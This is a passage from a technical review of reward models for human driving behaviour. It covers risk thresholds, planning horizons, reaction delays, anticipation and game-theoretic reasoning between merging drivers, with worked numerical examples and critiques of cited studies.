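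The comparison somewhat favours the network. He and colleagues built the risk curves from smooth pulses placed at the scripted manoeuvres, and a flexible network can learn that shape more easily than a fixed formula. The raters were also watching an automated car rather than driving, and people may feel differently about a gap they have chosen themselves. None of this measures the true probability of a crash. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* that crashes are usually too rare for researchers to estimate risk from crash counts alone.

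An error in the risk formula can hide a real limit. Suppose a driver always brakes when felt risk reaches 5, but the formula's estimate of that risk is typically off by two points. In the data, braking will appear to start at anywhere from about 3 to 7, and the sharp limit will look like a gradual trade-off.

### Telling a limit from a steep penalty

A limit that varies from one occasion to the next can look exactly like a noisy trade-off. Suppose the driver's limit follows a logistic distribution centred on C, with a scale of 1/β. The driver then enters a gap of risk r with probability

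P(enter) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(r − C)))

A Boltzmann-rational driver who gains C from entering and loses r to the risk enters with the same probability. Decisions about gaps with the same benefit therefore can't distinguish the two drivers, however many are observed. But if entering saves twice as much time, the centre of the curve moves to 2C for the driver who trades off risk and stays at C for the driver with a limit.

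This difference shrinks as the penalty gets steeper. Suppose that accepting risk r brings a benefit of ur and a penalty of krⁿ, with n greater than 1. The best level of risk is

r* = (u/nk)^(1/(n − 1))

Doubling the benefit u doubles the chosen risk when n = 2, but raises it by only 7% when n = 11. Detecting such a small change would take precise measurements of risk and many repeated choices by the same driver, which overhead video does not provide.

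Mistaking a limit for a penalty also distorts the recovered weights. Suppose a driver refuses the same risky gap whether it would save two seconds or four. An analyst who assumes a trade-off needs a safety weight at least twice as large to explain the refusal when the gap would save four seconds, even though the driver's limit has not changed.

Duration provides another test, because a penalty that adds up over time makes ten seconds of close following ten times as bad as one second, while a limit on momentary risk treats them alike. An experimenter could offer drivers a small saving in time for staying longer at the same moderate risk. In He and colleagues' study, two clips had peak risks of 5.4 and 5.1, but their averages over time were 5.4 and 2.8. Viewers rated only the worst moment, so the ratings do not show whether people would give up time to shorten the exposure.

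The models also differ when every action exceeds the limit, for instance after another car cuts in. A strict limit then leaves the driver no acceptable option, so the model needs an extra rule, such as choosing the least risky action. A driver with a finite penalty might still accept slightly more risk to avoid very hard braking. Ordinary driving rarely reveals this difference, because drivers of both kinds usually act before the danger becomes that great. Simulators can create such emergencies safely, but people who know they cannot be hurt may set a higher limit.

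## How do short planning horizons and reaction delays enter a reward model?

A driver who weighs risks correctly can still choose badly if important consequences lie too far ahead for the driver to consider, or if the scene has changed since the driver last perceived it. Reward models represent the first limit with a planning horizon and the second with a reaction delay.

### Three forms of short foresight

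Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver is stuck behind a truck that will leave the motorway in 13 seconds. The effort of changing lane subtracts 2 units of reward at the start. The change then adds 0.5 units per second from 3 seconds until the truck leaves, or 5 units in total. A driver who counts all 13 seconds changes lane, for a net gain of 3 units.

The simplest way to model short foresight is a cut-off, where the driver adds up the rewards of the next H seconds and ignores the rest. With H = 5, only two seconds of faster travel count, so the lane change is worth 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1 and the driver stays. The lane change has a positive value only if H exceeds seven seconds.

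Under discounting, later rewards fade gradually:

V = r₀ + d·r₁ + d²·r₂ + …

Here r₁ is the reward one second from now, and d, which many papers write as γ, is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At d = 0.9, a reward five seconds away counts at 59% of its full value. If the gain builds up continuously, the lane change is worth 0.25 at d = 0.9 and −0.98 at d = 0.8.

The third form is a moving window, which engineers call model predictive control. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) applies it to a driving reward learned by IRL. The computer finds the best sequence of actions over the next T steps, carries out only the first, then plans again from the new state. Behind the truck, a driver with a five-second window rejects the lane change every time they plan, because no window contains more than two seconds of gain.

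A moving window can also lead to a different choice from a single short plan. Suppose the driver's lane ends in 300 metres and the car is travelling at 25 m/s. A single five-second plan leaves out the end of the lane. With a moving window, the end enters the plan when it is 125 metres away, and the driver then merges late and in a hurry.

As with the late merge on the ramp, the assumed horizon changes what we can infer about the reward weights from the driver's choice. Staying behind the truck implies a lane-change penalty of at least 5 units if the driver has unlimited foresight, but at least 1 unit if the driver plans only five seconds ahead.

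The analyst needs to observe drivers in varied situations to tell a cut-off from discounting. When the truck stays for 13 seconds, a cut-off of six seconds and a discount factor of 0.88 both keep the driver behind it. If the truck stayed for 30 seconds, the value of moving out would rise from −0.08 to 0.58 for the discounting driver, who would then change lane, but it would remain at −0.5 for the driver with the cut-off.

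### How far ahead do people steer?

Researchers have studied foresight in steering for decades. They call the stretch of upcoming road that the driver uses "preview". According to *The Impact of Reference-Command Preview on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior* (2023), some studies suggest that people need about one second of preview to steer successfully, but how they use it is still unclear.

One family of models adjusts the steering wheel in proportion to an error in the car's turning rate:

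change in steering angle = −K × (actual turning rate − desired turning rate)

K is the strength of the response. The desired rate is the rate that would return the car to its intended path within the preview time. *Modelling visual-vestibular integration and behavioural adaptation in the driving simulator* (2018) reports that preview times between 1.4 and 2.2 seconds had reproduced human steering through a slalom, and fixes the value at 1.8 seconds for its own simulations.

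Other researchers have identified preview models from measured steering. In the simulator experiment in *Identification and Modeling of Driver Multiloop Feedback and Preview Steering Control*, people followed the centreline of a winding road at constant speed while gusts of wind pushed the car sideways. The gusts help separate a driver's response to the road ahead from their responses to the car's heading and to its position. A model with one preview point and five parameters captured all three responses.

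Keen and Cole (2012), in *Bias-Free Identification of a Linear Model-Predictive Steering Controller*, went a step closer to IRL with a method that identifies a moving-window controller from recorded steering by minimising the error in the predicted steering angle. Such estimates can be biased because a driver's random steering errors move the car, and the driver then corrects the movement. A careless fit can include these effects of noise in the estimate of the driver's plan.

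In these experiments, the experimenter tells people to follow the centreline, so the analyst knows the goal and can estimate the preview time from the steering. With traffic recordings, the analyst has to infer both the goals and the horizon from the same behaviour. The preview time someone uses to follow a bend is also not necessarily the horizon over which they weigh the benefits of overtaking.

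### Estimated horizons and assumed ones

Most driving IRL studies assume a horizon. Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, list five earlier models with a fixed one, including one of their own. They let the data choose the horizon, but only from three values. The driver models below differ widely in how far ahead the driver looks:

| Model | Foresight | How the researchers set it |
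|---|---|---|
| IRL lane-change model rebuilt by Siebinga and colleagues | 0.2 s | Fixed |
| Slalom steering in *Modelling visual-vestibular integration and behavioural adaptation in the driving simulator* | 1.8 s | Fixed, within a range that had worked before |
| Ozkan and Ma | 2, 3 or 4 s | Selected during fitting |
| Singh and colleagues | 3 s | Fixed |
| Huang, Wu and Lv | 5 s | Fixed |
| Hamdar, Mahmassani and Treiber | 5.0 to 5.1 s | Calibrated, but barely moved from the starting value of 5 s |

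Ozkan and Ma recorded one person following another car in a simulator through nine scenarios, 30 times each. They divided each drive into 12-second segments and split each segment into planning periods of two, three or four seconds. For each length, they fitted weights on acceleration, speed and following distance, then kept the length that left the smallest difference between observed and expected features. The selected horizon varied within and between scenarios, which they interpret as evidence that the driver's mental resources change over time.

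That interpretation goes beyond the evidence. In Ozkan and Ma's example segment, the fitted trajectories approached the recorded speed with all three horizons, so small fitting errors could determine which horizon appears best. Each planning period also restarts from the driver's current state, so a model with two-second periods has less time to drift from the data than one with four-second periods. On test trajectories, the typical error was 1.28 m/s in speed and 0.51 m/s² in acceleration. Ozkan and Ma do not report the error of a fixed-horizon model, so these figures do not show that a variable horizon improved the predictions.

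A fair comparison of horizons also needs the same amount of data for each. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) matches the length of the demonstrations to the horizon and keeps the total number of demonstrated states constant. For example, 600 seconds of driving would provide 120 five-second demonstrations or 60 ten-second ones.

The planning horizon that works best in a simulator need not be the one that people use. *BITS* (2022), a learned traffic simulator, performed about equally well with horizons of 10 and 20 time steps, but its failure rate rose significantly at 50 and 80. Its planner relies on predictions of other road users, which become less accurate further into the future. The result therefore reflects how far ahead a 2022 model could predict, and *BITS* suggests adjusting the horizon to the uncertainty of the predictions. People may also adjust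 their horizon this way, but the experiment did not test that.

### Can the data reveal both horizon and reward?

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied the joint problem mathematically, without driving data. They modelled decision-makers who discount future rewards and choose each action with some noise. If the analyst assumes the wrong discount factor, there may be no reward that reproduces the behaviour, so the analyst can detect the mistake. Otherwise, exactly one reward reproduces it, apart from an added constant, and that reward may be wrong.

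People who share a reward but differ in foresight supply more information, because a single reward has to fit them all. In experiments with more than two such people, Yao and colleagues found that a reward fitting everyone existed for only a small set of discount factors. The method has to prevent trivial answers, however, because a simple extension of one standard IRL algorithm sometimes gave several people the same discount factor even though their behaviour differed.

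It is hard to defend the assumption that drivers share a reward, because their recovered weights on speed and comfort vary considerably. A driver who stays behind a truck may not look as far ahead as one who overtakes, or may dislike changing lanes more. Comparing the same person under different viewing conditions is safer. An experimenter could gradually extend the visible stretch of road until the person's driving stopped changing. The reward would plausibly stay the same throughout, so the length of road visible at that point would indicate the person's planning horizon for that task.

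### Acting on old information

Reaction delay is easy to write down. If a driver without delay chooses an action from the current state s(t), a driver with a delay of τ seconds chooses from s(t − τ):

P(a at time t) ∝ exp(βQ(s(t − τ), a))

To represent a one-second reaction delay in a recording with ten frames per second, the model pairs each action with the scene ten frames earlier. A model of a more capable driver assumes that the driver uses the old scene to predict the current one, ŝ(t), and chooses according to Q(ŝ(t), a). The prediction should include the driver's own actions during the delay, since the driver knows whether they are already braking.

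In 2006, Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, built such predictions into their human driver model. It takes an ordinary car-following formula and replaces its inputs. Write g for the gap to the car ahead, Δv for the closing speed, and v and a for the driver's own speed and acceleration. The formula then receives

g′(t) = g(t − τ) − τΔv(t − τ)

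v′(t) = v(t − τ) + τa(t − τ)

Δv′(t) = Δv(t − τ)

The driver assumes that the closing speed has not changed since the old observation and uses it to estimate the current gap. If the gap was 50 metres one second ago and the cars were closing at 10 m/s, the driver responds to a gap of 40 metres. As long as both cars keep their speeds, this estimate is exact and the delay has no effect on the trajectory. If the car ahead has been braking at 3 m/s² for at least a second, the estimated gap is 1.5 metres too long and the assumed closing speed is 3 m/s too low.

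Drivers in the model can also respond to several cars ahead. Treiber and colleagues simulated a line of 100 cars behind a leader that slowed from 15.3 to 14 m/s. When each driver responded only to the next car, the disturbance died out for delays of up to 0.8 seconds. Responding to five cars raised this limit to 1.3 seconds. Crashes occurred only with delays above 1.8 seconds, longer than the 1.68-second gap between cars.

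In these simulations, anticipation offset delay so well that traffic behaved much as it did under the basic formula, which includes neither. Treiber and colleagues use this to explain why simple models with an instant response describe congestion well. *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics* uses this simplification and represents human drivers without an explicit delay.

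For an analyst who wants to know the delay itself, the same result is bad news. Suppose a driver takes some quantity x, such as the gap, as it was τ seconds ago and extrapolates it A seconds forward. When x changes smoothly,

x(t − τ) + A·ẋ(t − τ) ≈ x(t − (τ − A))

where ẋ is the rate of change. To a first approximation, the data reveal only the difference τ − A. A driver with a delay of 1.2 seconds who anticipates 0.8 seconds looks like one with a delay of 0.4 seconds and no anticipation. While the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s², the gaps to which these two drivers respond differ by only about one metre. An analyst who leaves anticipation out of the model will therefore underestimate the delay, and one who leaves out delay will underestimate anticipation.

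Sudden changes that the driver could not foresee give the most information about reaction delay, because the driver cannot compensate by extrapolating before the change is visible. Steady following contains few such changes, so modellers often choose a delay instead of estimating one. For example, *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving* (2019) assumes a spread of reaction times with a mean of 1.2 seconds.

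A model can also contain an unintended delay. Treiber and colleagues found that updating their simulated drivers every two seconds had about the same effect as a one-second delay. By the same logic, a reward model in which the driver commits to a five-second plan may have an effective delay of two seconds or more.

### Late braking and the weight on comfort

Suppose a driver is closing on a slower car at 10 m/s, with a gap of 50 metres. If the other car holds its speed, the constant braking that just avoids contact is

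b = Δv² / [2(g − τΔv)]

Every second of delay uses up 10 metres of the gap. The last column of the table gives the comfort weight k an analyst would recover by ignoring the delay. The calculation assumes β = 1 and a reward of −½kb² for braking at rate b, with every rate available from the start. The most likely k is then 1 divided by the average of b².

| Delay | Gap when braking starts | Braking needed | Recovered comfort weight k |
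|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 m | 1.00 m/s² | 1.00 |
| 1 second | 40 m | 1.25 m/s² | 0.64 |
| 2 seconds | 30 m | 1.67 m/s² | 0.36 |

All three drivers brake as gently as possible once they can respond. In a model without delay, harder braking looks like less concern for comfort, and the driver with a two-second delay seems to value comfort only about a third as much. Including the delay removes this error because the model then excludes gentler options that the driver never had.

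Assuming too long a delay causes the opposite error. If the driver could respond after one second but chose to wait for two, a model with a two-second delay treats the wait as unavoidable. The estimate then leaves out the driver's willingness to brake at 1.67 instead of 1.25 m/s², so the comfort weight comes out too high.

A short planning horizon can produce the same braking as a reaction delay. At the start, a collision is five seconds away. A driver with a four-second cut-off and no delay ignores it for one second, then starts braking at a gap of 40 metres, just like the far-sighted driver with a one-second delay. The two drivers brake differently when the approach is longer. If the slower car comes into view at 80 metres, the driver with the delay starts braking at 70 metres and needs a deceleration of only 0.71 m/s², while the short-sighted driver still waits until 40 metres and needs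 1.25 m/s².

### How long do drivers take to respond?

For many years, researchers looked for typical reaction times that applied across situations. In a 2000 review, Green proposed about 0.7 seconds for an event the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected signal such as a brake light, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Summala objected the same year that people respond to highly unexpected events in a second or less if the situation is urgent enough.

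Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) examined the question in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, using recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses. They estimated when each driver began to brake and related that moment to looming, the rate at which the image of the vehicle ahead grows relative to its size. Looming is roughly 1 divided by the time to collision, so a value of 0.2 per second means a collision is about five seconds away, as at the start of the braking example.

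In 142 events, the driver looked back at the road when looming had already reached 0.2 per second. All but one of these drivers began braking within a second, and the average delay was 0.42 seconds. Car drivers responded even faster when looming was higher. In the braking example, a delay of 0.42 seconds would raise the braking needed only from 1.00 to 1.09 m/s².

Drivers already watching the road when looming reached that level varied more. Of 122 such drivers, 80 began braking within the next second, 20 had started earlier and 22 took longer. These proportions do not describe ordinary traffic, because the dataset excludes drivers who responded early enough to prevent a near-crash.

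Timing the response from the brake lights ahead would often have been impossible. In 59% of the events that Markkula and colleagues timed, those lights were on throughout. The researchers instead suggest measuring the response as a share of the time available:

α = (t_brake − t_loom) / (t_crash − t_loom)

Here t_loom is when the driver first sees looming of 0.2 per second, and t_crash is when the vehicles would collide if the driver did not brake. This share depends much less on urgency than the delay in seconds does.

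Drivers also increased their braking more abruptly in urgent situations, when looming was high, so someone fitting a reward model with a constant weight on jerk could infer that drivers care less about comfort in an emergency. *Corrigendum to “A farewell to brake reaction times?”* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2019) changes the unit of the published jerk values from m/s³ to g per second. The original unit understates them by a factor of almost ten.

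The point from which to measure a driver's reaction time depends on what the driver expected as well as on how urgent the situation is. A driver approaching a red light expects the car in front to brake and may already be slowing down, so the driver doesn't need to respond suddenly to its brake lights. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, by Engström, Liu and colleagues, therefore measures reaction time from the first evidence that contradicts the driver's expectations. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) develops ways to compute how surprising such evidence is.

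In the study by Engström and colleagues, human annotators marked the start of the surprising evidence in 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes. They also marked when looming made the conflict clear. The time between these two points is the ramp-up time, and a straight line fitted to the data gave

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

with both times in seconds. If the danger is obvious at once, the line predicts a response after 0.63 seconds. If it takes two seconds to become clear, the prediction is 1.57 seconds. Green's constant of 1.25 seconds is too long for the first case and too short for the second.

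The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so the fitted line explains about 30% of the variance. Engström and colleagues also chose the looming threshold partly because it improved the fit. Simulator experiments show a similar relationship, however. Across four studies, the average response time ranged from 1.04 seconds in the study with the shortest following gap and the hardest braking ahead to 3.16 seconds in one with a gentler scenario. A process in which evidence builds up until the driver acts could produce this pattern. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) reproduce response timing in three kinds of conflict with a model that includes such a process.

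Part of a long response time may also be a deliberate wait. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes how drivers react to an oncoming vehicle as a sequence of stimulus, wait and response, which depends on the time left, the uncertainty and the available ways out. Waiting can be sensible if the other driver is likely to return to the correct lane and swerving is dangerous. A reward model that counts the whole interval as reaction delay treats this decision as a physical limit and loses information about the driver's priorities.

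A single fixed delay causes different errors in different situations. Suppose the analyst sets the delay τ to 1.2 seconds. If a driver brakes 0.5 seconds after a sudden threat appears, the model doesn't yet allow a response, so the fit has to treat the braking as noise. If the same driver takes 1.6 seconds to respond to a threat that develops slowly, the extra 0.4 seconds look like a choice to brake late, which lowers the estimated comfort weight. The driver would seem to have different preferences in the two situations, even if the only difference was how quickly the evidence arrived.

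## How far do drivers reason about one another?

A driver on a ramp may also wait because the driver behind the gap looks unlikely to yield. That driver may be guessing what the ramp driver will do. Most of the reward models described so far leave out this mutual guessing by taking the other cars' movements as given. Game theory offers two main ways to model it. Level-k reasoning limits how many steps of guessing each driver takes. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), both drivers choose noisily and each correctly anticipates the other's noise.

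### One merge, several predictions

Suppose the ramp driver can enter or wait, the motorway driver can yield or hold speed, and both choose at the same moment. Each cell gives the ramp driver's reward first and the motorway driver's second. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Motorway driver yields | Motorway driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp driver enters | 2, −1 | −3, −3 |
| Ramp driver waits | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

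The ramp driver does better by entering if the chance that the other driver yields is above 60%, and the other driver does better by yielding if the chance that the ramp driver enters is above a third. The game has two Nash equilibria in which each driver sticks to one action. Either the ramp driver enters and the other yields, or the ramp driver waits and the other holds speed. The theory does not determine which equilibrium two strangers will reach.

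Level-k reasoning starts from a level-0 driver, who does not think about other drivers' choices. If level-0 drivers choose at random, a level-1 ramp driver expects the other driver to yield half of the time, so entering is worth −0.5 and the ramp driver waits. A level-1 motorway driver expects to lose 1.5 by holding speed and 1 by yielding, and so yields. Level-2 drivers expect the other driver to be level 1, so the ramp driver enters and the motorway driver holds speed.

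A level-2 ramp driver therefore merges smoothly in front of a level-1 motorway driver. Two level-1 drivers wait for each other, and two level-2 drivers have a near miss. Both failures occur in real traffic, but neither is possible in the two Nash equilibria above.

The quantal version of level-k adds softmax noise to each driver's choice and to each driver's picture of the other. QRE has the same noise but no levels. If p is the probability of entering and y the probability of yielding, QRE requires

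p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(5y − 3)))

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3p − 1)))

Solving these at β = 1 gives p = 0.64 and y = 0.71:

| Assumption, at β = 1 | Ramp driver enters | Motorway driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Both level 1 | 38% | 62% |
| Both level 2 | 53% | 53% |
| Both level 3 | 42% | 64% |
| QRE | 64% | 71% |

In this game, the predictions eventually approach the QRE as the level rises. At β = 3 the two equations have three solutions, including one where the ramp driver nearly always enters and one where the ramp driver nearly always waits. An analyst who fits a QRE to consistent drivers therefore needs a rule for choosing among solutions.

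The rewards an analyst infers depend on how deeply the analyst assumes drivers reason about one another. Suppose ramp drivers enter 64% of the time, and the analyst knows every reward in the table except the gain from entering when the other driver yields. If the analyst assumes QRE, the estimated gain is 2, which is correct. If the analyst instead assumes level-1 drivers, who underestimate how often others yield, the estimate is 4.15, and the analyst would conclude that drivers value getting ahead about twice as much as they do.

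A driver's level also means little unless the level-0 rule is known. For example, a ramp driver enters at level 1 if level-0 motorway drivers always yield, but only at level 2 if level-0 drivers choose at random.

### Inferring levels and rewards together

*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* fits the reward weights without fixing anyone's level in advance. It assumes that each driver keeps one level throughout a merge, gives all levels equal probability at the start and updates them after every action:

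P(level k | actions so far) ∝ P(latest action | level k) × P(level k | earlier actions)

In the example, if the ramp driver is initially equally likely to be level 1 or level 2, seeing the driver enter raises the probability of level 2 to only 58%. A real merge provides more evidence because the model records an action every half second. However, the update treats errors at successive steps as independent, so one lasting misjudgement can look like strong evidence for a level.

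The researchers took 30 merges for training and 15 for testing from a Chinese site in the INTERACTION data. The reward includes comfort, safety and progress. Progress rises with speed and with the share of the sideways move completed. Level-0 drivers treat other cars as stationary objects and maximise their immediate reward.

The study compared this model with two others that used the same features. One made every driver level 1. The other assigned a leader and a follower in advance, and fitted each driver's reward as a response to the path that the other driver really took. The researchers then used each model to regenerate the test merges:

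| Assumption | Correct decisions on whether to yield | Average distance from the real paths |
|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred | 93% | 10.86 |
| Everyone level 1 | 73% | 17.38 |
| Leader and follower fixed | 60% | 24.02 |

The paper gives no unit for the distances. The percentages match 14, 11 and 9 correct merges out of 15, so the gap between the first two models may be three merges.

The recovered weights also differed. With inferred levels, the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the driver already in the lane cared mainly about progress and comfort. The researchers find this plausible because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to the others. When everyone was level 1, both drivers seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. With fixed roles, the weights of the driver in the lane depended on where the fitting started, so some of the 15 runs ended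 with an emphasis on safety and others on progress.

One test merge suggests why the simpler models did worse. Both real drivers accelerated at first, but then the driver already in the lane slowed and the other merged ahead. The level-1 model produced a standoff that ended only when the merging lane was about to run out. In the leader-follower model, each driver adapted to the other's recorded path, and the merging driver gave way, unlike the real one.

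That is good evidence against modeling every driver as level 1 or giving each driver the other's future path, but weaker evidence that people reason in levels. The paper does not report which levels it inferred for the real drivers, or how it set the levels when regenerating the test merges. If the researchers inferred them from those same merges, the model had information about the outcome that the level-1 model lacked. They did not test a QRE on the driving data. They also doubt that levels stay constant, since some drivers seemed to compete for the higher level at the start of an interaction.

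### Adding distorted probabilities

A driver who reasons about others may still misjudge the odds. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) combined quantal level-k reasoning with cumulative prospect theory (CPT), including its distorted decision weights. It tested the combination in a simulation, without cars or human participants, in which two people had to leave a room by different doors without bumping into each other.

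Level-0 people in this model accommodate the other person's next move. A level-1 person therefore expects the other to give way and pushes ahead, while a level-2 person expects the other to push ahead and holds back. Without CPT, pairs of level-1 people succeeded least often in 100 simulations, and pairs with one level-1 and one level-2 person succeeded most often.

CPT improved the results when both people were level-1 and worsened them for the other pairs. The researchers set the probability-weighting parameter γ to 0.5, which gives a 90% chance a weight of 59% and a 10% chance a weight of 20%. A level-1 person is nearly sure that the other will give way, so the weighting makes them less sure and more careful. A level-2 person, who thinks the other is unlikely to give way, puts too much weight on that chance and becomes bolder. The same distortion can therefore look like caution or aggression,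 depending on what a person expects of others.

Tian and colleagues then tried to recover the rewards, γ and the levels from 100 simulated pairs of paths. They identified the correct level for 86% of one person's paths and 92% of the other's. The correlation between recovered and true rewards averaged 0.88, compared with 0.54 for a leader-follower model without CPT. Since the paths came from the model they were fitting, these results show that the method can work when its assumptions are true. The two models differ in both their treatment of risk and their depth of reasoning, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

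Every reward in the simulation is at least 1 and the reference point is zero, so loss aversion has no effect. The researchers also fix β at 1, which in most reward models only sets the unit of reward. Here the exponent α transforms the rewards nonlinearly again at every step, so changing the unit can't have the same effect as changing β, and fixing β is therefore an assumption about how consistent people are.

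### Twenty-five models of a busy intersection

*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) makes a broader comparison, using drone footage of 3,649 vehicles at an intersection in Waterloo, Canada. It builds 12,526 games around the vehicles turning left or right. In each game, drivers first choose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then a path for the next five seconds.

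The 25 models fall into three families. In the first, all drivers are level 0 and pick the action with either the highest best-case payoff or the highest worst-case payoff, rather than choosing at random. The second family mixes level-0 and level-1 drivers, with about half of the drivers estimated to be at each level. In the third, drivers aim for a Nash equilibrium in which each sticks to one action, but they make errors. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is how much less the action earns than the equilibrium action. Unlike in QRE, drivers do not allow for each other's errors.

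The equilibrium family did best overall. On held-out data, four of its five models beat all the level-0 and level-1 models. The fifth, in which drivers imagined only one possible path for each manoeuvre by another car, predicted worst of all 25 models. In the models that fitted the full data best, drivers also imagined the extreme paths another car could take.

This result seems to contradict the premise of level-k reasoning that people rarely reach an equilibrium, but none of the models included level-2 drivers. Traffic lights and priority rules also determine who should go first at this intersection, so drivers may reach an equilibrium more easily there than on a ramp.

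The equilibrium models also had an advantage on some of the measures. When a game has several equilibria, the formula uses the smallest shortfall. In the ramp game, entering belongs to one equilibrium and waiting to the other, so both have a shortfall of zero. The model therefore gives each a probability of 50% at any β, and the driver's choice provides no information about β. Sarkar and Czarnecki estimate β from the average shortfall, so games like this raise the estimate without improving the predictions, which makes held-out likelihood safer evidence than β.

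β varied more across situations within each model than between models. For example, it was particularly high for drivers in the middle of a right turn. A level-0 model had the highest average β for aggressive manoeuvres. The researchers conclude that no single model suits every situation. But they had fixed the weights in advance (0.25 for distance from other vehicles, 0.5 for respecting pedestrians' priority and 0.25 for progress), so β also reflects any mismatch between these weights and the situation.

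### Safety first, or safety against progress?

In a later paper, *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) object that β lumps together indifference between options, uncertainty about several goals and faults in the model. They replace it with a safety aspiration level, the least safety a driver is comfortable with, on a scale from −1 to 1.

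Their level-0 drivers follow one of two simple rules. An accommodating driver waits if they can do so safely enough, and otherwise goes. A non-accommodating driver goes if they can do so safely enough, and otherwise waits. Level-0 drivers can therefore respond to a changing scene without thinking about anyone else's goals.

A level-1 driver infers another driver's aspiration level from what that driver does. If a non-accommodating driver waits when the safest way of going scores 0.1, and goes when it scores 0.4, that driver's aspiration level is between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers conclude from tests on two large traffic datasets that these rules describe level-0 drivers well.

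In *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023) compared reward weights, which trade safety off against progress, with aspiration levels, which set a threshold for safety. They used 1,667 games at an intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a crosswalk. In the weighted version, drivers judge an action by a weighted sum of its safety and progress. In the satisficing version, they judge it only by its progress if its safety exceeds their aspiration level, and only by its safety otherwise. For every decision, the researchers looked for a weight or an aspiration level that would make the driver's choice optimal.

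There was always a suitable weight, but this is weak support for weighted rewards. When one action is safer and the other makes more progress, some weight will justify either choice. The satisficing version was easier to contradict. Assuming that drivers were in a Nash equilibrium, it could explain 68% of decisions at the intersection, 97% at the roundabout and 100% at the crosswalk.

The fitted weights clustered near the extremes, which the researchers interpret as drivers attending mainly to safety or mainly to progress. Their example of a right turn suggests that the fitting method may instead produce this clustering. In the example, the driver waits while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. If the two weights add up to 1, waiting is optimal for any safety weight above 0.39. The method picks the weight that makes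 the chosen action look best, which is 1. That weight implies that the driver cares only about safety, although a nearly even balance fits the choice equally well.

The aspiration levels, by contrast, were mostly near zero, which the researchers take as a sign of stability. But in the same example, waiting is optimal for any aspiration level from −0.9 to 1. When a range of values fits, the researchers plot its midpoint, which here is 0.05. On a scale from −1 to 1, wide ranges tend to have midpoints near zero, regardless of drivers' actual aspiration levels.

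The prediction test is more informative. Sarkar and colleagues trained a regression tree to predict the weight or aspiration level from the driver's speed, the manoeuvre, the type of location and the reasoning model. In held-out games, these predicted values gave better accuracy than equal weights on safety and progress with every reasoning model. Weighted rewards predicted better at the intersection and roundabout, and satisficing predicted better at the crosswalk. Some of the improvement may come from speed reflecting a decision already made, since a driver who has decided to wait is probably already slowing down.

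### Cut-ins that ignore the reply

A model can be written as a game without testing whether drivers anticipate each other. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) studied drivers in the highD dataset who could cut into a gap of 1 to 4.5 seconds in the next lane. A case counts as a cut-in if the driver changed lanes within three seconds of the end of that opportunity, and otherwise as a stay. About 78.5% of the cases are stays.

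Song fitted four reward models with a sequential form of QRE, in which the driver considering the cut-in first estimates how likely the driver behind the gap is to yield. The benchmark was the 2022 lane-change model by Wang, Li and colleagues, whose temperature changes during the manoeuvre. In the results below, precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that really happened, and recall is the share of real cut-ins that the model predicted:

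| Model | Accuracy | Cut-in precision | Cut-in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% |
| Basic features | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
| More detailed features | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| Features of the last half second added | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| Simulated outcomes added | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |

The best precision and the best recall come from different models. Always predicting a stay would be more accurate than any of the models, at 78.5%, but would miss every cut-in. The benchmark's precision conflicts with its other results. It correctly predicted 39.0% of the cut-ins and 74.3% of the stays, which implies a precision of about 29% when 78.5% of cases are stays. The improvement over the benchmark is therefore probably much smaller than the elevenfold gain Song reports.

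In the first three of Song's models, cutting in has the same utility whether or not the other driver yields. If that utility is U and the chance of yielding is y, the expected utility is yU + (1 − y)U = U. This doesn't depend on the other driver's response, so each model reduces to an ordinary softmax choice by one driver. The second model gives the other driver separate rewards for yielding and holding speed, but these can't affect the predicted cut-in, so its higher precision must come from its extra features.

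The recovered weights are also hard to interpret. Song lets the weights absorb β but restricts each to between −2 and 2, which limits how consistent drivers can appear. Three of the four weights that Song highlights as insights into drivers' priorities are exactly 2, so the limit set their values. Song also gives cut-ins extra importance in the fitting because they are rare. This helps to detect them but makes drivers seem keener to cut in than they are.

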